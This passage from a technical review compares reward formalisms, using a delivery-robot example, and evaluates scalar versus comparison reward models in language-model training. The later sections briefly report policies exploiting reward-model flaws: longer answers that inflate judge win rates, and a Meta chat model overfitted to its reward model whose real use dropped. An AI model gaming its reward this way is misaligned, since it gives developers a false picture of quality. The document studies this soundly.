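Another option is to keep several rewards separate. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, gives each step a list of rewards and accepts a policy if its return for every reward in the list reaches a threshold.

Two rewards are enough for the two shifts. For example, the lift can have rewards (1, −1) and the corridor (0, 0), with γ = 0.9 and thresholds of 2 and −8. The robot's discounted number of lift trips must then be between 2 and 8. CL (4.7) and LC (5.3) meet this condition, but CC (0) and LL (10) do not.

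Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its discounted visits to each state-action pair. Miura proves that suitable rewards and thresholds exist exactly when no unacceptable policy's point is a weighted average of acceptable policies' points. This condition always holds for deterministic policies, as long as no acceptable policy makes the same visits as an unacceptable one. This takes at most one reward per unacceptable policy, but there can be many unacceptable policies. For example, a nine-square grid with four directions has 262,144 deterministic policies, and all but four of them mix directions.

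Thresholds can also allow policies that the designer didn't consider. A robot that flips a coin each shift to choose its route makes 5 discounted lift trips on average, so it passes the test above, but it uses the same route twice on half of all days.

### Best policies without a reward

Colaço Carr and colleagues proved that a complete, transitive and consistent order always has a best policy in tasks of limited length, even if no reward represents the order. This also holds in non-Markov environments, where what happens next can depend on the whole history.

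Their theorem guarantees a deterministic best policy and gives a way to recognise one without using numbers. After every history that can occur, following the policy must be at least as good as taking any single action and then following the policy. If the preferences come from a reward, this condition becomes the *Bellman optimality equation*, the standard test for an optimal policy.

In one of their examples, any plan that might injure somebody is worse than every plan that can't. Among risky plans, less risk is better, and among safe plans, a higher average score is better. If we mix a better and a worse safe plan with the same risky plan, in the same proportion, the two mixtures carry equal risk and are tied. This violates independence but not consistency, so no reward can represent this order, even one with memory.

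In a known environment, however, a reward can often lead to the right policy. Suppose every risky deterministic policy has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an injury, and policies otherwise differ by at most 10 in expected reward. A penalty of more than 100,000 per injury then gives every safe policy a higher expected reward than every risky one. The designer has to know both numbers to set this penalty, which may be too small in another building.

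Colaço Carr and colleagues also prove that a Markov reward with fixed weights over time can express a set of preferences exactly when two conditions hold. The preferences must depend only on how often each state-action pair occurs, counted with those weights, and they must satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms over these frequencies. Pairwise margins also depend only on frequencies, but they don't have to be transitive.

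### Testing margins on the same goals

In the Markov decision contests of Colaço Carr and colleagues, an optimal policy has an average margin of at least zero over every other policy. These contests can express any goal of maximising an average reward, and the examples above show that they can express other goals too.

Suppose the robot should use the corridor, the lift and the courtyard equally often. An even split earns the average of the three rewards, but always taking the highest-reward route earns at least that much. No reward can therefore make the even split the only optimum.

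A cyclic margin does. Let the corridor beat the lift, the lift beat the courtyard and the courtyard beat the corridor, each by 1. If the robot's shares are p for the corridor, q for the lift and s for the courtyard, its average margins are

- s − q against the corridor
- p − s against the lift
- q − p against the courtyard.

An optimal policy needs all three to be at least zero. They add up to zero, so each must equal zero, and the shares must be equal.

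No margin between the fast and slow routes can make "fast half the time" the only optimum. If one route beats the other, the robot should always take it, and if they tie, every split is optimal. Margins therefore can't express the damage limit either.

**A different route in each shift.** CL and LC together spend the same time on each state-action pair as CC and LL together. For any opponent X, the average margins M̄ therefore satisfy

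M̄(CL,X) + M̄(LC,X) = M̄(CC,X) + M̄(LL,X).

If X is CC, the right side is M̄(LL,CC), because a policy has no margin over itself. If X is LL, it is M̄(CC,LL). By antisymmetry, these two values sum to zero, so the four margins on the left do too. If CL and LC are optimal, none of those four margins can be negative, so all of them are zero. CC and LL therefore also tie with each other, and all four policies are optimal, just as with a reward.

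**Always the same way.** Now suppose the office accepts only CC and LL. The calculation above rules this out too, but so does a more general argument. For each opponent, the average margin must be at least zero, and this condition is linear in the policy's occupancy measure. If two occupancy measures meet it, so does any weighted average of them. The set of optimal occupancy measures is therefore *convex*, which means it contains every point between any two of its members.

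When every policy settles into one long-run pattern, each of these points belongs to some policy that uses only the current state. A robot that flips a coin in each shift is halfway between "always corridor" and "always lift", so if both fixed policies are optimal, the coin-flipping policy must be too. By the same argument, no margin can accept only the policies that always move in one direction on a grid.

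Contests always have an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, so no margin can require the robot to gamble only when it is already ahead. To make behaviour depend on the past, the designer can add information such as past earnings to the state, or ask people to compare trajectories. A labeller who sees a whole day can prefer two different routes to the same route twice.

For this goal, a score for each day would work just as well as a comparison, as long as the labeller judges the day as a whole. Comparisons are necessary only if the preferences between days form cycles or have margins that aren't additive.

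Even trajectory comparisons can't express modal goals, such as keeping a way back, across environments. If a robot works in one room all day and never tries the door, its trajectory is the same whether or not the door is locked, so a comparison based only on trajectories must treat the two cases alike.

### Repair the preferences or change the formalism?

One response to these failures is to repair the preferences. Bowling and colleagues hold that no coherent goal involves cyclic preferences. They accept that people often behave irrationally, but distinguish how people pursue a goal from how they express it.

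They also propose a principle called *sequential consistency*, which follows from independence but is harder to reject. It requires that the best way to continue from a situation not depend on what might have happened instead. The damage limit violates this principle. Suppose a coin flip sends the robot either to a depot that has both routes or to one that has only the slow route. The robot can always take the fast route at the first depot and still damage only 1% of parcels on average. If it were certain to go to the first depot, it could take the fast route only half the time. The right behaviour at the first depot therefore depends on whether the robot might have been sent to the other one.

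For a single robot, that looks like a mistake. But if the office runs a thousand robots, about half of them are actually at the other depot, and customers experience the average damage rate. The limit is then a reasonable goal, and the formalism should accommodate it. Cycles in group preferences are also hard to repair, because they can arise even when no member has made an error.

Changing the formalism is often practical. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for lexicographic priorities, constraints, risk and some modal goals. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat a reward as a notation whose meaning is a preference between policies. They list eleven such notations and rate eight as more expressive than Markov reward. Markov rewards also make planning easy, however, so expressiveness isn't the only consideration. Abel and Ho leave open which conditions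 a goal ought to satisfy.

The choice depends on which condition fails. If the goal depends on the past, expanding the state to include the relevant history usually preserves the goal but makes learning harder. If the preferences violate independence or transitivity, the designer has to decide whether the violation is an error or part of what people want.

The table shows whether each form can single out the acceptable policies without enlarging the state. A bare order, which ranks the actions in each state, is the only form that covers states the robot never visits, because the others depend on what happens. Vector rewards use Miura's thresholds.

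| Goal | Bare order | Scalar reward | Vector reward | Pairwise margin | Trajectory comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow one deterministic policy in the states it visits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximise an average reward | Only if the order already reflects long-run value | Yes | Yes, if the best average is known | Yes | Yes |
| Use three routes equally often | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
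| Use a different route in each shift, or always the same one | No | No | Only among deterministic policies | No | Yes |
| Deliver as fast as possible with at most 1% damage | No | No | Yes, if the best speed is known | No | Approximately, if runs are long enough to show the damage rate |
| Gamble only when already ahead | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Keep a way back in one known building | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
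| Keep a way back in any building | No | No | No | No | No |
| Choose a particular action in a state the robot never visits | Yes | No | No | No | No |

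## Do comparison models beat scalar reward models in language-model training?

In language-model training, the prompt is the state and the response is the action. The task usually ends with the response, and labellers compare only responses to the same prompt.

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt determine the scores only up to a constant, which can differ for each prompt. This matters only if someone compares scores across prompts. Nie and colleagues tried using low scores to find prompts that Meta's chat characters handled badly, but the scores often reflected features such as conversation length rather than difficulty.

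Researchers have compared scalar reward models with comparison models more in language-model training than anywhere else, because the setting is simple and the data plentiful. They have measured how often each kind of model predicts the preferred response, and how good a language model becomes when trained on feedback from each kind. The two results can differ because training changes the language model's responses and favours those that the reward model overrates.

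### Predicting which response people prefer

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their General Preference Model, which uses embeddings instead of scores, could learn cyclic preferences. They built the cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate ratings for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and instruction following. For example, they looked for three responses where A was more honest than B, B was more helpful than C, and C was more honest than A. They then labelled A as preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, without telling the model which criterion applied.

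The General Preference Model predicted 100% of the preferences correctly in all four datasets. A Bradley-Terry model built on the same language model scored 50.0%, 61.6%, 62.4% and 62.9%.

A scalar reward model can't represent a cycle of three preferences, so it gets at most two of the three comparisons right, an accuracy of 66.7%. Zhang and colleagues compare their Bradley-Terry results with the 50% expected from guessing, but three of the four results were close to the 66.7% maximum.

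The test shows that embeddings can learn cycles, but it provides little evidence about human preferences. Each dataset had only 216 to 363 examples, the models trained on them for 50 passes, and the test comparisons came from the same data. The cycles exist only because the criterion changes from one comparison to the next, so a separate score for each criterion could fit every label.

Zhang and colleagues also describe two examples as preference cycles under unchanged criteria, but they explain them by suggesting that different evaluators might prefer different responses for different reasons. In the first example, the three responses have total ratings of 14, 13 and 17, which gives a clear order.

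*RewardBench*, a more realistic test, measures how well a model can tell a better response from a worse one in chat, safety and reasoning tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same 80,000 or so comparisons. With a language model of 2 billion parameters, average accuracy rose from 74.9% for Bradley-Terry to 82.3% for the General Preference Model. With one of 8 billion parameters, the gain was smaller, from 90.6% to 91.9%.

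These results are for the best of four embedding sizes, chosen by its score on the test itself. That choice matters little for the 2B model, because every size beat Bradley-Terry by at least 5 points. The 8B result is less certain. When Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the design, such as the scales that depend on the prompt, the resulting 16 versions scored between 90.2% and 91.9%, and three did worse than Bradley-Terry.

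The ability to represent cycles can't explain the gains on RewardBench, because the test consists of separate pairs and some set of scores would order every pair correctly. Embeddings may have been easier to train. The General Preference Model's loss also had a scale setting, tuned on validation data, that the Bradley-Terry loss lacked.

Nie and colleagues compared the accuracy of their scoring network and their joint classifier. Both started from the same 70B language model and learned from the same judgements about which of two chat responses was more engaging. Three annotators judged each pair. The researchers tried three ways of choosing the training labels, one of which kept only the pairs on which all the annotators agreed.

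| Model | Accuracy on unanimous pairs | Accuracy on one random annotator's labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scoring network | 70.6–71.0% | 58.9–60.2% |
| Joint classifier | 72.1–72.9% | 60.6–61.5% |

On unanimous pairs, the classifier was 1.5 to 2.0 points more accurate than the scalar reward model, depending on the training labels. It could compare the two responses directly, but it had no advantage in size or data. Munos and colleagues found a similar gap for summaries. On the random annotator's labels, neither model improved much on the 59% it scored before training, because people often disagree about what is engaging.

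### Turning comparisons into rewards

Most reinforcement learning algorithms need one reward per response, so developers have to convert the comparisons into a single number for each response. They usually average the margins, count the wins, or compare each response with fixed references.

**Average margins.** Zhang and colleagues' training method, *General Preference Optimization* (GPO), samples K responses to a prompt and gives each one its average margin against the whole group:

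ŝ(i) = (1/K) Σ M(i,k), summing over the K responses.

Under Bradley-Terry, this is the response's score minus the group's average score. In general, it is the best-fitting score from the Hodge decomposition, so it leaves out the cyclic part of the preferences. With one sample of each of the robot's three cyclic routes, it ties the lift with the courtyard, as the Borda rule does, even though the lift is preferred to the courtyard.

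As in SPO, the cycle can still influence training, because the averages depend on what the policy currently produces.

Counting wins keeps less information. In the example with one sample of each route, every route has one win, so the agent has nothing to learn from. When there is no cycle, four responses always get 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, however large the gaps between them.

Suppose the true scores are 10, 1, 0.9 and 0.8. GRPO subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation:

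| True score | Result from scores | Result from win counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.73 | 1.34 |
| 1 | −0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | −0.58 | −0.45 |
| 0.8 | −0.60 | −1.34 |

Win counts reinforce the second response even though it is barely better than the last. But they also limit the damage if the reward model's score of 10 was wrong.

Win counts also don't show whether a whole group of answers is good or bad. If all eight answers to a mathematics problem are wrong, a grader that marks each one right or wrong gives them equal rewards, so GRPO doesn't reinforce any of them. Win counts would still reinforce the least bad answer.

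**Fixed references.** A response can instead earn a point for each reference response it beats. As with a single fixed reference, the result is an ordinary score. It distinguishes two responses only if they get different results against at least one reference. Once all the policy's responses beat every reference, they all earn the same reward and learning stops.

### Higher win rates and longer answers

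Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with each kind of reward model, in three rounds. They tried two training methods, GPO and Wu and colleagues' SPPO, which differs from Swamy and colleagues' SPO. They tested the resulting policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge comparing each response with one of its own.

Such judges tend to favour longer answers, so the benchmark also includes a *length-controlled* win rate that corrects for this bias. The table shows the results after the third round, where BT stands for Bradley-Terry and GPM for the General Preference Model.

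| Method and size of reward model | Raw win rate, BT | Raw win rate, GPM | Length-controlled, BT | Length-controlled, GPM | Extra length with GPM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPO, 2B | 44.2% | 48.3% | 42.2% | 37.7% | 20% |
| GPO, 8B | 38.6% | 41.5% | 40.4% | 39.0% | 65% |
| SPPO, 2B | 42.1% | 45.6% | 40.0% | 36.1% | 17% |
| SPPO, 8B | 40.9% | 41.6% | 42.6% | 39.5% | 22% |

The General Preference Model led to a higher raw win rate in every row, but also to longer answers and a lower length-controlled win rate. After the first round, each kind of reward model had been ahead on length-controlled win rate in two of the four rows. After the second round, the Bradley-Terry policies were ahead in all four, and they remained ahead.

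Zhang and colleagues suggest that their General Preference Model may be better at recognising comprehensive answers, which are naturally longer. If so, correcting for length would hide a real improvement. But their results on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades responses to a series of questions, don't support this suggestion. The policy whose answers were 65% longer scored 7.54 out of 10, compared with 8.26 for its Bradley-Terry counterpart and 8.03 for the model before training. The other three third-round comparisons were close, and the General Preference Model scored higher in one.

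The experiment doesn't show that comparisons themselves cause long answers. In GPO, doubling all the margins doubles the change that each update aims for. The two reward models may produce margins of different sizes, so the policies trained with the General Preference Model may simply have moved further in each round. A fairer test would compare policies that had moved equally far from the starting model.

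Zhang and colleagues also tried a version of GPO that adjusts each update for the length of the response. After one round with the 2B reward models, the length-controlled win rate was 45.6% for the General Preference Model and 45.5% for Bradley-Terry. Without the adjustment, the same judge had given the General Preference Model's policy a length-controlled win rate of 55.7% at the same stage. The adjustment also did not make the answers shorter.

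### Counting wins

*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a larger benefit from comparisons. It used generative reward models, which write an assessment of two responses and then name the better one.

A common way to get a reward from such a model is to have it compare the response with one reference and use the probability of a favourable verdict as the reward. But the written reasoning usually determines the verdict, so the probability ends up near 0 or 1 and the reward is little more than a yes or no. Wang and colleagues found that 88% of the probabilities from a similar model, which grades one response at a time, were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

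They proposed counting a response's wins instead, either against the other responses in its group or against eight *anchors*, which are responses that a fixed reference policy generated in advance. They trained a scalar reward model and a generative comparison model on the same 40,500 human preferences, then used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B, sampling eight responses to each prompt.

The table shows the results with 8B reward models. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled. ArenaHard and WildBench test models on difficult user requests, and MATH-500 tests them on mathematics problems.

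| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard 2 | WildBench | MATH-500 | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 | – |
| Scalar reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 42.0 | 8.2 hours |
| Probability of beating one reference | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 | 10.5 hours |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 46.4 | 13.2 hours |
| Wins against eight anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 47.8 | 10.6 hours |

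Both ways of counting wins beat the scalar model on all four tests. They also beat it on AlpacaEval when the researchers trained a Qwen model with 3B reward models. On MMLU-Redux, a knowledge test, training on wins only roughly maintained Llama's performance. Llama scored 55.4 before reinforcement learning, 52.7 after training on scalar rewards, and 55.1 or 55.4 after training on wins, depending on the counting method.

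The last three rows use the same comparison model, so the differences between them come from how the researchers used it, including how many comparisons they made. For eight responses, the probability method needs 8 comparisons, counting wins within the group needs 28, and using eight anchors needs 64.

To check whether the extra comparisons explained the gain, Wang and colleagues gave every method the same number of comparisons in a test with 3B reward models. Repeating the comparison with a single reference and taking a majority vote gave an AlpacaEval score of 32.8. Counting wins within the group gave 36.4, and counting wins against anchors gave 35.8. Comparing a response with several different answers is more informative than comparing it with the same answer several times, because repeatedly beating one mediocre answer shows only that the response is better than mediocre.

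The scalar model, which this test did not include, had other disadvantages in the experiment besides computing time. The preference data included the annotators' written explanations, but only the generative model learned from them, and the scalar model was trained only on labels. The generative model also reasoned before each verdict, which the scalar model couldn't do.

Cycles don't explain the gain either. Counting wins against fixed anchors can't represent a cycle, yet it did better than counting wins within the group on all four tests in the table. Wang and colleagues also tried removing cycles from the group version by overriding the comparisons with the weakest support. This raised the AlpacaEval score by 0.6 points with the 3B reward model and 1.9 with the 8B, as one would expect if most of the cycles were noise.

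Wang and colleagues argue that win counts preserve the size of quality differences, because a much better response also beats more of the others. This is only partly true. After they remove the cycles, the eight responses always have 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0 wins, so the gap between two responses' win counts reflects how many others rank between them, however good or bad those others are.

### One judge, used in different ways

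A better test of comparison itself would use the same reasoning model to grade single responses and to compare them. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) includes such a test in its study of RLLM, a method that uses a language model as the reward model.

Both the judge and the policy started as Qwen3-1.7B, and only the policy changed during training. The policy wrote eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts from real conversations. The judge reasoned about one, two or three responses at a time and scored each from 0 to 10. A response's reward was its average score over all the judgements that included it, so unlike a win count, it kept some information about the size of the differences between responses.

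In the pairwise versions, the judge received each pair in both orders. The version that used less compute compared every response with a *pivot*, a response picked at random from the group.

| What the judge saw | Judgements per prompt | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | ArenaHard 2, hard prompts | ArenaHard 2, creative writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | – | 37.5 | 39.2 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
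| One response | 8 | 40.1 | 46.2 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| Each response with the pivot | 14 | 41.0 | 42.8 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| Every pair | 56 | 43.9 | 49.2 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| Every triplet | 56 | 42.0 | 48.1 | 10.1 | 13.1 |

Comparing every pair of responses did better than grading single responses on all four measures. The gap on hard prompts was clearly larger than the reported error ranges, but the ranges for creative writing overlapped. Using triplets improved results further only on hard prompts.

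But comparing every pair took seven times as many judgements, each with more text to read. With the pivot, the number was closer to that for single responses, and the length-controlled win rate was 0.9 points higher, but the raw win rate was 3.4 points lower. Much of the advantage of comparing every pair may therefore come from averaging more judgements. Grading each single response seven times and averaging the grades would have tested this.

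They also trained policies on two public scalar reward models, each with 8B parameters. These policies scored 43.0 and 38.0 on length-controlled AlpacaEval, against 43.9 for the policy trained with the judge that compared every pair. The judge's policy also did better on hard prompts (8.5 against 6.0 and 4.3), but one of the scalar models' policies did better on creative writing (15.8 against 14.7). The judge had about a fifth as many parameters as each scalar model, but it used far more computation per prompt because it reasoned about every pair twice.

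For mathematics, Aggarwal and colleagues used judges that graded one response at a time rather than comparing responses. They trained Qwen3-1.7B without reference answers and averaged its results over five competitions.

| Reward model | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 35.2 |
| Best of three scalar models (7B) | 36.1 |
| Reasoning judge, Llama 3.1 8B | 35.7 |
| Reasoning judge, Qwen3-1.7B | 38.8 |
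| Reasoning judge, Qwen3-32B, with extra training as a judge | 43.4 |

A reasoning judge can therefore beat a scalar reward model without comparing anything. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the comparison model was also the only one that reasoned, so reasoning may explain some or all of its lead over scalar rewards. But reasoning isn't enough by itself, since the Llama judge did slightly worse than the best scalar model.

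The better format may also depend on the task. A mathematical answer is right or wrong whatever the alternatives, so a judge can grade it on its own. Creative writing has no such standard. Aggarwal and colleagues chose pairwise judging for open-ended requests because earlier work had found those responses easier to evaluate side by side.

### Does better prediction lead to a better policy?

Comparison models' gains on tests like RewardBench are a good reason to use them only if more accurate reward models reliably produce better policies, and the evidence for that is weaker than one might expect. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the 8B Bradley-Terry model was 15.7 points more accurate on RewardBench than the 2B one, but the policies trained with the 8B model had lower raw win rates after three rounds under both training methods, SPPO and GPO. Their length-controlled win rate was 2.5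 points higher under SPPO but 1.8 points lower under GPO.

The source of the test responses matters too. Aggarwal and colleagues trained three copies of the 32B judge on responses from different language models. Each copy became more accurate at judging responses like those it had trained on, but only the copy trained on the policy's own responses led to a better policy than the original judge. The policy trained with that copy averaged 43.4 on the mathematics competitions, compared with 41.9 for the original judge and 41.1 and 40.4 for the other two copies.

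Accuracy measured before training can be misleading for both scalar reward models and comparison models. Nie and colleagues kept their scoring network for reinforcement learning, although their joint classifier was slightly more accurate.

Nie and colleagues also compared GRPO with Online DPO, which learns from pairs of responses, in a test with real users. Starting from the same model and data, GRPO raised a measure of how regularly people used the chat characters by 1.5% more than Online DPO did. They think the likely reason is that GRPO uses the scores of all the sampled responses, which gives more detailed feedback than pairs do. The test compared two ways of updating a policy, so it doesn't show whether a scoring network or a joint classifier is the better source of feedback.

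A high win rate under the reward models also did not guarantee more use by real users. On prompts from user traffic, the estimated win rate of version 12 over its predecessor was 70.7%, well above the usual 50–65%. On prompts from internal testing, it was only 43.7%. When Meta released version 12, use per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overfitted to the reward model. They now aim for an estimated win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning.
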